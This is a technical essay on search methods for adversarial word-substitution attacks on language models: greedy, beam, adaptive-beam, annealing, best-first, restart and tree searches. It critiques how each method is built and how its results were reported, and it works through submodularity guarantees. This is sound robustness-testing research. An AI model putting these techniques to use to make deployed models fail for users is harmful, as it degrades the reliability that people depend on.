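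AGBS divides a text into clauses and hides a verb or plural noun in each. BERT then ranks the words that could fill the gap, and AGBS keeps the top 13,000. AGBS starts in the middle of this list and measures how similar the changed text is to the original so far. It moves up the list, towards words BERT ranks as more likely, if the similarity is below 0.8, and down if it is above 0.8. It then goes on to the next clause.

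The published AGBS algorithm uses only similarity to the original to guide its choice of words. It never queries the model under test while choosing them, so it can't keep the edit that brings the model closest to failure. This means it isn't a greedy search in the usual sense, despite its name. It isn't a binary search either, because it moves a fixed number of places instead of halving the list. The paper describes parts of the procedure as beam search.

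Zhang and colleagues compared AGBS with eight other methods on GPT-3.5-turbo. On one set of mathematics questions, AGBS had a success rate of 60.6%, compared with 53.8% for the best rival. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the rates were 62.1% and 50.4%. On reading comprehension, AGBS led by less than 0.1 percentage points.

This comparison isn't controlled. The researchers took the success rates for six of the eight rivals from PromptBench, a software library for testing language models, instead of running all the methods under the same conditions. *PromptRobust* (2023), by the PromptBench team, alters the instructions that accompany a question, whereas AGBS alters the question itself. It also reports the relative drop in overall performance, which can be negative if the altered instructions help the model. All three of AGBS's SVAMP figures in the GPT-3.5-turbo comparison are identical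 to those the AGBS paper reports elsewhere for GPT-4o, so at least one of the two sets may be mislabeled.

The results for individual models are also uncertain. AGBS reduced GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 27.5% to 2.5%, a success rate of 91%. The paper gives a sample size of 300 questions, but 27.5% of 300 isn't a whole number. All the GSM8K accuracies in its main results are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of 40. If so, 10 of 11 correct answers became wrong. Accuracy on unaltered questions also varied a lot between runs. For one small Llama model on GSM8K, it ranged from 25% to 55%, although the search settings that changed between runs can't affect unaltered questions. So some of the answers that AGBS seemed to turn wrong might have changed anyway.

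It is also unclear whether the altered questions kept their meaning. A word from the middle of a list of 13,000 is unlikely to be a near-synonym of the word it replaces, and a different verb in a mathematics problem can change the correct answer. A similarity of 0.8 between two sentences doesn't rule out such a change.

The paper includes one controlled comparison, between AGBS and a version that always takes the middle word from the list. Adjusting the choice of word raised the success rate on GPT-4-turbo from 36% to 91%. But both versions follow a single path, so the experiment can't show whether a second path would have helped.

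## The case that a plain beam also converges too early

Some critics of greedy search think ordinary beam search also converges too early. In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues write that a fixed beam width "often leads to premature convergence", because the quality of the first edits largely determines the paths that follow. They also object to a fixed width because a narrow beam leaves too few alternatives early in a search, when the program has tested little of the space, and a wide beam wastes queries later, when the texts in the beam have become similar.

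The beam search code in the TextAttack library shows how a plain beam can lose high-scoring texts. It makes every allowed edit to every text in the beam, then chooses the next beam only from the new texts, however high the old ones scored. It also replaces its record of the best text in every round, even if the new one scores lower. In the earlier example with four edits, the beam of two tested abc (0.48) but would return abcd (0.47).

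Losing b did more damage in that example. The search would have found bc if it could have backtracked, that is, gone back to b and edited it again. Keeping a record of the best text isn't enough here, because b was never the best text.

### Letting old texts compete with new ones

BeamAttack makes the smallest change to the plain method. Zhu and colleagues choose each new beam from the old and new texts together:

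Bₜ₊₁ = the K highest-scoring texts in Bₜ ∪ N(Bₜ),

where K is the beam width, Bₜ is the current beam and N(Bₜ) contains every text the program can make by editing the next word in the ranking. A plain beam would choose from N(Bₜ) alone. With the merged choice, the scores in the beam can't fall from one round to the next, and a word stays as it is if all its substitutes do harm.

In the a-b-c example, BeamAttack found bc with a width of three because the original text survived the first round, so the program could later make b without a. But each word in the example had only one substitute. BeamAttack takes up to 50 substitutes from each of its two sources and keeps ten texts. If ten substitutes for the first word raise the score at all, they fill the beam, and every later text has that word changed. This is most likely for the highest-ranked words, since they affect the model's confidence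 most. BeamAttack also permanently discards any text that falls out of the top ten.

### A beam that changes its width

ABS, the adaptive beam search of Xiao and colleagues, also edits the words in order of importance. It uses a preset width in the first round and then calculates a new one in each round:

b = (b_max − b_min) × (share of candidates that improved) + b_min.

A candidate has improved if it lowers the model's confidence in the right label compared with the text it came from. In most of the experiments, b_min was 1 and b_max was 6. The researchers found that longer texts and more robust models needed wider beams, so they raised b_max to as much as 10.

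Suppose the beam holds two texts with scores of 0.45 and 0.40, and the next word has five substitutes, so the program makes ten new texts. Four edits of the second text improve on it, with scores of 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.41. The other six new texts score below 0.40. The share of new texts that improve is 0.4, so the new width is 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3, and the program keeps the texts with scores of 0.44, 0.43 and 0.42.

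If no candidate improves, the width is 5 × 0 + 1 = 1, and ABS becomes a greedy search. Xiao and colleagues reason that a lack of improvement means the current paths are unlikely to lead anywhere valuable, so the program should focus on the most promising text. However, a lack of improvement also occurs at a local optimum, where alternatives are most useful. ABS keeps six paths when nearly every edit raises the score, even though a single path would probably do well in that case.

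Narrowing the beam saves queries, since trying ten substitutes for the next word takes 60 queries with six texts but only ten with one. The width can return to six in the following round, but all six new texts then come from the one that survived and share every edit it contains. ABS edits one word per round and leaves the less important words for last, so a bad round may only mean that the word edited in that round doesn't matter. A more cautious rule would leave the beam as it was and go on to the next word.

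ABS also keeps a record of the best text so far. After choosing a new beam, it replaces the worst text in the beam with the recorded text if the recorded text scores higher. In the example, the text scoring 0.45 replaces the one scoring 0.42, so the next round starts from texts scoring 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43. After a round in which every edit lowered the score, the recorded text replaces the only text in the beam.

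Xiao and colleagues call this backtracking, but it may help mainly because it lets ABS leave a word unedited. In their pseudocode, every new text contains a substitute for the current word, so only the reinserted text can leave that word unedited. Without it, ABS would have to change each word in turn, even one whose substitutes all lowered the score. A search with one path could get the same benefit by skipping such words.

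Reinsertion also can't undo a misleading edit. In the a-b-c example, a is misleading because it raises the score, so every later record (a, ab and abc) contains it. If a comes first in the ranking, ABS still can't reach bc at any width.

The pseudocode and the written description also differ on which text the program reinserts. In the description, it reinserts the best text from before the current round. In the pseudocode, it updates its record of the best text before reinserting it. If the round has just produced a new best text, the program therefore replaces the worst text in the beam with a second copy of the best one. A beam of two would then hold the same text twice, which amounts to greedy search. ABS avoids this only if the program follows the description or removes copies.

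### Accepting worse texts

BASFuzz combines a beam with simulated annealing, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 1983 and named after the slow cooling of metal. Ordinary simulated annealing follows one path. It tries a random change and always accepts it if the score rises. If the score falls, it accepts the change with probability

exp(Δ / τ),

where Δ is the change in score, which is negative here, and τ is the temperature. The temperature starts high and falls during the search, so the program accepts many bad changes at first and few at the end.

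This allows a search to leave a local optimum. Suppose an annealing search has reached ab (0.45) in the a-b-c example and is allowed to restore original words. To get to bc, it can undo a, which lowers the score to 0.35, and then add c, which raises it to 0.60. At a temperature of 0.1, it accepts the first step with probability exp(−1), or 37%. At 0.02, the probability is exp(−5), or 0.7%.

Xiao and colleagues object that ordinary annealing can miss good sequences of edits because it follows one path, and that its fixed cooling schedule can't adapt to the search. BASFuzz therefore keeps a beam of texts and, in each one, tries up to ten substitutes for the next word in the ranking. Each new text enters a pool with the annealing probability. The program then sets the beam width, usually keeps the best text so far, and fills the remaining places at random from the pool.

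BASFuzz measures Δ against the original text, whereas ordinary annealing compares each new text with the current one. A text that has lost ground since the previous round is therefore certain to enter the pool if it still scores higher than the original. Even a text that scores lower than the original usually enters, because the temperature falls so slowly:

τ(t) = τ(0) / (1 + γ ln(1 + t)),

where t is the number of rounds, τ(0) = 1 and γ = 0.3. The table shows the chance of accepting a text whose translation has a BLEU score 0.1 higher than that of the original, which is a step in the wrong direction. For comparison, the last column uses a common type of schedule that multiplies the temperature by a constant in each round, here 0.8.

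| Rounds | BASFuzz temperature | Chance of acceptance | Chance when the temperature falls by 20% per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 86% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 83% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 79% | about 0% |

The annealing step removes few texts, so most of the selection is left to the random draw. The weights in the draw are similar to exp(−BLEU), so they vary little. A text with a BLEU score of 0.25 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn first than a text with a score of 0.35, although it is much closer to the failure threshold of 0.2.

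The best text so far has better odds. BASFuzz keeps it with probability

p_e = 0.9 + 0.1p*, where p* = exp(−BLEU of the best text) / Σ exp(−BLEU of each text in the beam).

If the beam holds two texts with BLEU scores of 0.25 and 0.35, p* for the better one is 0.52 and p_e is 0.95. Xiao and colleagues don't always keep the better text because they worry that all the paths would then converge on one local optimum early in the search. But p_e can't fall below 0.9, so the best text rarely drops out.

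The resulting beam consists of the best text so far and a nearly random selection of the others. This weakens the influence of early scores, since a middling text can survive where a plain beam would drop it, but a useless middling text is about as likely to survive as a useful one. If the pool holds 20 texts and two places are open after the best text has taken one, each of the others has about a one in ten chance of being kept. As in ABS, a word can stay unedited only in the retained best text, so BASFuzz can't reach bc either if a comes first in the ranking and each word has one substitute.

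### Setting the width by entropy

BASFuzz sets its beam width using Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread over several shares. The program divides the loss of each text, which for translation is its negative BLEU score, by the sum of all the losses. This gives a share pⱼ for each text. The entropy is then

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

and the new width is

bₜ₊₁ = max(b_min, min(b_max, bₜ(1 + H / b_max), bₜ + σ)).

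The settings are b_min = 2, b_max = 6 and σ = 1, and the search starts with a width of two. If two texts both have a BLEU score of 0.40, each has a share of one half and H is 0.69. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 0.69 / 6), or about 2.2.

According to Xiao and colleagues, high entropy means that the paths differ and the beam should be wider, while low entropy means that the paths have become alike. Their formula does the opposite, because entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. Two texts with the same BLEU score give the maximum of 0.69, and texts with scores of 0.40 and 0.30 give 0.68. A second problem is that, for typical scores, H depends mostly on how many texts the program counts and hardly at all on how much their scores differ.

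The formula also can't reduce the width, because every term inside the minimum is at least as large as bₜ as long as the width is no greater than b_max. The width shrinks only in a separate step of the algorithm, which subtracts one whenever the best text takes a place. This happens in at least nine rounds out of ten, and the formula adds at most one per round, so the two changes usually cancel out. Taken literally, the algorithm would need more than 30 rounds on average to reach its maximum of six texts. For most sentences, BASFuzz would therefore run with two or three texts throughout, without the wide early phase its designers intended.

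### A queue instead of a beam

A program can also avoid dropping texts by storing all of them. Best-first search keeps every text it has scored but not yet edited in a priority queue, a list that returns the best item first. It takes the best text from the queue, makes every allowed edit to it, adds the results to the queue and repeats. If a path stops improving, the next text from the queue may come from a much earlier stage of the search.

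In the a-b-c example, best-first search first scores a, b and c. It then edits a, which gives ab and ac, and ab, which gives abc. Editing abc and ac gives nothing new, so the search edits b next, and the second edit gives bc. This is the failure, which the search finds with its seventh query, one more than a beam of two needs. By then it has tested every other text, which shows the method's weakness. If a misleading branch contains thousands of texts that score above 0.35, the program may run out of queries before it returns to b.

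*ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for testing language models. In the paper's illustration, greedy search gets stuck with the model 71.4% confident in the right label, while best-first search returns to another branch and lowers the confidence to 49.7%. ABFS stands for adaptive best-first search, and "adaptive" refers to how it ranks words. Whenever the program takes a text from the queue, it removes each word in turn to measure how much that word matters in that text. It then adjusts the result using up to five earlier records for the same word.

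Ranking the words again for each text taken from the queue keeps the rankings up to date. In the earlier film review, "moving" could rise to the top once the program had replaced "gripping". Each new ranking takes an extra query per word. For the 20-word sentence, this adds at most 20 queries to the 100 needed to edit one text in every possible way.

ABFS also lets a new text enter the queue only if it scores higher than the best text so far, which removes much of the queue's benefit. In the a-b-c example, with a at the top of the ranking, the program first tests a and adds it to the queue. It then rejects b and c because they score lower than a. Next it adds ab, which leads to abc, and then the queue is empty. ABFS misses bc for the same reason greedy search does.

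If the program tested the words in reverse order, c, b and a would all enter the queue, since each scores higher than the one before. The search would later return to b and find bc. Starting with the most important words makes ranked search efficient, but here it keeps alternatives out of the queue. Several substitutes for the same word can still enter, because the program updates its best text only after it has tried them all. The queue therefore mainly stores different ways to replace the words the program tried first.

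Xiao and colleagues also mention that best-first search is guaranteed to find an optimal solution under certain conditions. That guarantee applies to versions that rank each text by the edits already made plus an estimate of those still needed. ABFS orders its queue by the model's confidence alone, so it has no such guarantee. The query limit would prevent a complete search of most texts anyway.

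A program can limit the queue itself instead of what may enter it. *A Memory-Bounded Best-First Beam Search and Its Application to Scheduling Halide Programs* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combines a queue with a beam in this way for a different problem. Its method has three parameters, while an ordinary beam has one.

### Restarting greedy search

All four methods are more complicated than random restarts, which rerun greedy search from different starting points. The program first runs an ordinary greedy search. If that doesn't make the model fail, it picks another first edit at random, keeps it whatever its score, and continues greedily. It repeats this until it makes the model fail or runs out of queries.

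In the four-edit example, where the beam of two failed, greedy search tests ten texts without success. Restarting from b or c then finds bc in the next round. Restarting from d leads back to ad, abd and abcd and fails after three new queries, but any further restart succeeds.

Greedy search with restarts can also have exactly the same query limit as a beam. For the 20-word sentence, the first greedy run takes at most 1,050 queries. Each restart takes at most 950, because the program has already scored all the single edits. Greedy search with seven restarts therefore takes up to 7,700 queries, the same as a beam of eight. With restarts, each first edit keeps its own path until the end, whereas candidates built from one first edit can fill the whole beam.

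Random starts also make it possible to find failures that no reasonable beam would reach. Consider again the pair of edits that rank 40th and 60th among the 100 possible first edits. Seven restarts find it if at least one of them begins with either edit, and the probability of this is

1 − (92 × 91) / (99 × 98) = 14%.

Most of the queries in these restarts test combinations of three or more edits. If the program instead stops each restart after one more round, which takes 95 queries, it can run 70 restarts within its query budget, and the chance of finding the pair rises to 92%. This only works for failures that need two edits. If a failure needs three edits that all look useless alone, the program must choose the second by its score, and it will usually choose wrongly.

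The ABFS paper says that restarts and backtracking are known remedies for local optima but tend to repeat edits that have already failed. Repetition matters less when the program stores its results, as TextAttack does. Restarts could still waste effort if many different first edits lead to the same later texts. The papers on BeamAttack, ABS, BASFuzz and ABFS don't compare their methods with greedy search with random restarts, so they don't show whether their more complicated remedies work better.

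### Tree search

Random restarts learn nothing from earlier runs. Monte Carlo tree search does, by recording how well each edit has worked and returning more often to the promising ones. It treats the possible sequences of edits as a tree, with the original text at the root. The program repeatedly follows a path down the tree, tests something new at the end of it, and adds the result to the record of every edit on the path. A common rule for choosing the next edit e is to take the one with the highest value of

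average result after e + c√(ln N / nₑ),

where N is the number of visits to the current text, nₑ is the number of times the program has chosen e there, and c determines how much it explores. The second term is large for edits that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose the program has followed 12 paths in the a-b-c example. Nine started with a and had an average score of 0.44, two started with b and averaged 0.40, and one started with c and scored 0.20. With the formula's constant c set to 0.1, the values are 0.49 for edit a, 0.51 for edit b and 0.36 for edit c. The program therefore returns to b even though its average is lower than a's. A plain beam can't return to b after dropping it, and a best-first search does so only after exhausting everything with a higher score.

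In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues used tree search to test language models that make driving decisions in a simulator. Their edits made larger changes to the prompt than replacing a word. The program could choose a cautious or an aggressive driving style, leave out any of four types of sensor data, remove the worked examples, add noise to the measurements or shuffle the details. At least one type of sensor data had to remain, so there were 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible settings for each traffic situation.

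The program asked the model for five decisions under each setting and measured how undesirable they were, for instance by how much they varied. The reward for an edit was the resulting change in this measure:

rₖ = U(sₖ₊₁) − U(sₖ),

where U(s) is the undesirability under setting s and starts at zero. Added up along a path, these rewards equal the undesirability at the end of it. An edit that temporarily makes the model behave better therefore doesn't count against a path that later leads to a failure, whereas a beam might drop the path at that point.

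Chakraborty and colleagues compared full search trees, which covered all 240 settings, with smaller ones that visited about 60. They used 20 traffic situations for each of three models with three to eight billion parameters. When the program searched for varied decisions, the models gave more than two different answers under 43% to 47% of the settings in the smaller trees and 45% to 46% in the full ones. The researchers conclude that the smaller trees search efficiently. But a random quarter of the settings would, on average, contain the same share of such settings as the full tree, so a search that was good at finding them should have had a higher share.

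Testing every setting is also possible here, but it takes 24,000 answers for one model in 20 situations, which the researchers say can cost more than $100. The 20-word sentence has 3.7 × 10¹⁵ changed versions. The formula for choosing edits can't compare all 100 first edits until the program has tried each one. Chakraborty and colleagues limit how many different edits the program may try at each point, and raise the limit as the program returns to that point more often. In a search over word substitutions, such a limit would again make the result depend on which edits the program tried first.

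## How edits combine, and what a nonlinear decision boundary explains

A common explanation for the failures of greedy search is that language models have nonlinear decision boundaries. In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues cite these models' "nonlinear and highly sensitive decision boundaries" as their reason for adding simulated annealing to beam search. A decision boundary separates inputs that get one label from inputs that get another. With two labels, it lies where each has a probability of 50%.

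"Nonlinear" can refer to the curve that turns a model's internal total into a probability, or to edits whose effects depend on one another. The curve does not hurt greedy search, but dependence between edits can cause the search to fail.

### When every edit adds a fixed amount

A classifier with two labels usually computes a number called the logit and converts it into a probability. If p is the probability of the wrong label, then

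logit = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, so the model fails when the logit rises above zero. Probability follows an S-shaped curve as the logit increases, so the effect of adding 1 to the logit depends on its starting value. The probability rises from 12% to 27% if the logit starts at −2, and from 50% to 73% if it starts at 0.

Suppose a text has a logit of −2, and three edits raise the logit by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, regardless of what else the program has changed. Greedy search makes the edits in that order.

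| Edits made | Logit | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The best set of k edits always consists of the k edits with the largest effects. Greedy search adds these one by one, so after each round it holds the best possible text with that number of edits. This is true even though the probability is a curved function of the text, because a higher logit always means a higher probability. A beam therefore couldn't improve on greedy search here.

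Tasks with three or more labels are less simple, because the usual score adds up the probabilities of all the wrong labels. Suppose the right label has a logit of 3, two wrong labels have logits of 0, and the search may change only two words. One edit adds 2.7 to the first wrong label, and two other edits add 2 each to the second. Greedy search starts with the edit worth 2.7, which lowers the probability of the right label from 91% to 56%, while either of the others would lower it only to 71%. After a second edit, the right label is still the most likely, with 47%. The two edits worth 2 would together have given the second wrong label a logit of 4 and made the model fail. Greedy search therefore misses a successful attack even though each edit adds a fixed amount to a logit. Comparing the right label with one wrong label at a time would avoid the problem.

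### Interactions in the a-b-c example

In the earlier a-b-c example, the edits do depend on each other. The interaction of b and c is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 0.60 − 0.35 − 0.20 + 0.10 = +0.15 in probabilities and +0.21 in logits.

| Pair | Interaction in probabilities | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| a and b | −0.20 | −1.37 |
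| a and c | −0.08 | −0.73 |

Whether two edits interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in logits or probabilities. In the example where every edit adds a fixed amount, the edits worth 1.0 and 0.8 have no interaction in logits but an interaction of +0.07 in probabilities, which comes entirely from the curve. An interaction in probabilities is therefore not enough to show that greedy search might fail. In the a-b-c example, the interactions remain in logits, so the curve can't explain them.

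Greedy search fails in the second round mainly because a interferes with the other edits. Separately, a adds 1.79 to the logit and b adds 1.58. If these amounts added up, ab would score 0.76 and greedy search would succeed in that round. The positive interaction between b and c matters much less, since bc would score 0.55 without it.

Positive interactions are a greater problem for greedy search when edits work only together. If two edits each leave the logit at −2 but together raise it to 1, greedy search can't distinguish them from useless edits in the first round. Such combinations can make greedy search fail, as can edits that interfere with each other, but curvature alone does not.

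The decision boundary in the a-b-c example is linear. One rule gives b and c one point each, gives a minus one point, and predicts that the model fails when the total is above 1.5. This rule labels all eight texts correctly, because only bc scores above 1.5. Greedy search fails because the scores of texts that do not yet make the model fail lead it towards a. If either of two edits alone makes a model fail but both together do not, the boundary is nonlinear, because no weighted total can reproduce that pattern, even though greedy search succeeds in the first round.

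High sensitivity isn't a good explanation either. If small changes often flip a model's output, more failures need only one edit, and greedy search finds all of those.

For translation, the BLEU score can itself make edits interact, because it counts matching word sequences. One wrong word in the middle of a translation breaks two two-word sequences, but two adjacent wrong words break three, not four. Edits that cause neighbouring errors may therefore lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, even if the model makes the errors independently.

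### Diminishing returns

Greedy search has a guarantee for some scores with interactions. A score f is submodular if an edit never gains more after other edits than it would have gained before them:

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y),

where Y contains every edit in X and possibly more, and e is an edit that is not in Y. This is equivalent to saying that no two edits ever have a positive interaction, whichever edits the program has already made. The review of a "gripping" and "moving" story breaks this rule, because replacing one adjective matters more once the other has gone.

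Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) showed in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in a submodular score. The result also assumes that adding an edit never lowers the score and that only the number of edits is limited.

Suppose the best set has k edits. Adding all of them to the current text would close the gap between the text's score and the best score. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so one of them must close at least 1/k of it. Greedy search picks an edit that is at least as good, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

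But a tester needs the score to cross a threshold, and 63% of the best possible rise may not be enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the best set of edits raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach only 0.42, or 0.475 for sets of two edits, where the guarantee is 75%. The best set would have to reach 0.73 to guarantee that greedy search reaches 0.50 for sets of any size. In the a-b-c example, greedy search's best pair scores 0.45, only 70% of the possible rise. It can fall below 75% because b and c have a positive interaction.

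The guarantee is also weaker when words have several substitutes, since the program can use only one per word. In this setting, greedy search is guaranteed only half of the best possible rise when the score is submodular. Suppose the score is submodular and the first word has substitutes p and q, which raise it by 0.21 and 0.20. The second word has one substitute, r, which raises the score by 0.20 but adds nothing after p. Greedy search picks p and ends with a rise of 0.21, which is 53% of the 0.40 that q and r would give together.

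A related result suggests how much extra paths could help. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, considered a program that tries every set of q items as a starting point and completes each one greedily. If it may choose K items in total, its guarantee is

1 − ((K − q) / K) × ((K − q − 1) / (K − q))^(K − q).

With four edits to choose, ordinary greedy search has a guarantee of 68%. Running it once from every possible first edit raises the guarantee to 78%, but with 100 edits available this takes on the order of 100 times as much work. No method with the same order of work can have a better guarantee. A beam that discards most first edits takes less work, but the 78% guarantee doesn't apply to it.

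### Scores that are nearly submodular

Weaker guarantees exist for scores that break the rule only slightly. In *Submodular meets Spectral*, Das and Kempe (2011) introduced the submodularity ratio γ. It is the lowest value, over all groups of edits and all starting points, of the sum of the edits' separate gains divided by their joint gain. The ratio is at least 1 if the score is submodular, and 0 if some edits gain nothing separately but something together. Das and Kempe proved that when greedy search chooses variables for a linear regression, it achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result.

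Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, extended this to any score that never falls when the program adds an item. Their guarantee is

(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)),

where α, the curvature, measures how much an item's gain can shrink after the program has chosen others. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 in this case. If both are 1, the formula gives the familiar 63%. If γ is 0, the guarantee disappears.

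In the a-b-c example, b and c raise the score by a total of 0.35 when applied separately and by 0.50 together, so γ is 0.70. In the example with fixed logits, the three edits raise the probability by a total of 0.33 separately and by 0.46 together, so γ is 0.71. The ratios are almost the same, although greedy search fails in the first example and is optimal in the second. The guarantee doesn't cover the a-b-c example because adding a to bc lowers the score. In the other example, it guarantees greedy search at least 51% of the largest possible rise, and greedy search achieves all of it. A low γ therefore doesn't mean that greedy search will do badly.

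### Proofs for simplified text classifiers

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies this theory to adversarial text. It shows that finding the best combination of edits is NP-hard for a general classifier, so no known method is efficient in every case. Replacing the classifier with a linear approximation at the original text makes the problem easy, because each word then contributes a fixed amount.

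They then prove two theorems showing that certain classifiers are submodular. One concerns a convolutional network, which passes filters over short windows of text and keeps each filter's strongest response. It assumes that windows don't overlap, that the final weights aren't negative, and that no edit lowers a filter's response. The proof uses the fact that a maximum has diminishing returns. If a filter's strongest response is 0.5, an edit that produces a response of 0.8 in another window raises the maximum by 0.3. If a different edit has already produced 0.7, the same 0.8 response raises it by only 0.1.

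This proof works for windows of one word. For longer windows, Lei and colleagues treat the window as a single unit, which isn't valid if the program edits one word at a time. Suppose the strongest response is 0.5 and another window, two words long, has a response of 0.1. Editing either of its words adds 0.3, which brings its response to 0.4 and leaves the maximum at 0.5. Editing both brings it to 0.7 and raises the maximum by 0.2. The two edits raise the maximum only when made together, even though the classifier meets the theorem's conditions.

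The other theorem covers a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. It requires the state to be a single number, the weights to be positive, and the function that updates the state to flatten as its input grows. Under these conditions, an edit that raises the state has less effect if earlier edits have already raised it. Lei and colleagues tested models with convolutional windows of three words and a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, so neither proof applies to them. Both theorems also leave out the final conversion into probabilities, which can create positive interactions between edits when the probability is below 50%.

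The researchers' own search method uses the gradient to pick the five most promising words, tries combinations of their substitutes and keeps the best text. It follows one path but can change several words at each step, so it can find edits that work only together and doesn't rely on diminishing returns. The table compares it with greedy search and with a method that relies on the linear approximation. All three attacked the convolutional classifier with the same substitutes and could change up to 20% of the words.

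| Texts | Linear approximation | Greedy | Five words at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The poor results in the first column show that a linear approximation is a bad guide to real edits. It may ignore interactions between edits and also misjudge single edits, since even a near-synonym can be far from the original word in the embedding. Changing five words at once may also have an advantage because the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during the test. Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide the effect of a single edit.

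### Search that can swap edits

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses local search, which can undo or swap edits as well as add them. In each round, the search tries every such change to the current text and makes the one that raises the score most. It stops when no change raises the score. In the a-b-c example, it goes from a to ab, then swaps a for c and finds bc. This takes seven queries, one more than beam search with a width of two.

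For a submodular score, Liu and colleagues prove that local search achieves at least half of the best score if some word has more than two substitutes. Otherwise, either the text it finds or the text with exactly the opposite choices achieves at least a third. Unlike the 63% guarantee, these guarantees hold even if some edits lower the score. For scores that aren't submodular, they prove a weaker bound that depends on how much the score violates submodularity. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) gives a similar bound for images.

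They also checked whether real classifiers are submodular. In one film review, a substitution raised BERT's probability for the wrong label by 0.0000029 when made first and by 0.0000048 when made after another edit. The interaction between the edits is also positive in logits, so the conversion from logits to probabilities doesn't explain it alone. But the probability was still only about 0.00003, so neither edit brought the model close to misclassifying the review.

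A larger check used 100 texts from each of three datasets, each with a different classifier. Only one of the 300 texts had a submodular score. Greedy search may still have done well on the other 299, because one tiny positive interaction between edits is enough to violate submodularity, and the conversion from logits to probabilities can produce one by itself.

Their comparison of greedy and local search is more informative. Both methods chose from the same substitutes and could change up to 25% of the words. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

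| Model and texts | Greedy | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB film reviews | 99.83% (2,103) | 99.93% (2,220) |
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 91.21% (3,967) | 94.16% (4,332) |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 film reviews | 93.56% (257) | 94.07% (295) |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 88.65% (266) | 88.90% (343) |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 74.48% (173) | 74.71% (246) |
| BERT, SNLI | 75.78% (174) | 76.43% (233) |

Local search gained less than one point on average. It helped most on IMDB reviews with BERT, where it removed about a third of greedy search's failures using 9% more queries. Elsewhere, few failures seem to depend on undoing a misleading edit, which fits the small gaps between greedy and beam search in the 2020 benchmark. However, local search can also fail when several edits must change at once.

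### Interactions in large language models

These classifiers are much smaller than current language models, which may combine words differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured interactions in 50 open models as they answered multiple-choice questions. For a pair of words, the basic formula is

v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

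where v is the logit of the right answer. It has the same form as the interaction of two edits. However, Qin and colleagues mask words instead of replacing them, and they mask the rest of the question and its answer options too. A search for adversarial text leaves most of the other words in place.

They found that a small share of interactions had large effects and most had almost none. In the cases they illustrate, the largest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce the model's output closely. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in several models, using 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset. If word substitutions behave similarly, greedy search would work on many texts and fail on those where one of the few large interactions keeps it from finding a successful combination of substitutions.

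The large interactions were also unstable. Qin and colleagues made small changes to the wording or format around a question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Many changed substantially even when the answer didn't. Interactions among a few words were more stable than those among many, especially in larger models. An edit to the instructions could therefore change which edits to the question work well together, and a ranking made beforehand would not reflect this.

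In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how much is lost by treating words as independent. They masked parts of the input to two eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and fitted two kinds of approximation to the results. One added up the separate effects of the parts, and the other included interactions between them. The approximation with interactions predicted the models' outputs better and identified groups of words or sentences whose removal changed the output more. This is evidence against relying on a simple word ranking, but it doesn't test greedy search, which remeasures effects after each edit.

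The same researchers found a pattern that would help both greedy and beam search. When a group of words or image patches had a large joint effect, smaller groups within it usually did too. For example, if three words had a large joint effect, so did most pairs of those words. More than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word or patch were also among those with the largest effects. If this held for edits, few successful combinations would consist entirely of edits that look useless alone. But the test used DistilBERT, a small classifier, and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It also averaged effects over many masked versions of an input, while a search starts from one complete text. *SPEX* (2025), which introduced the earlier version of the method, likewise reports that large effects tend to involve few words.

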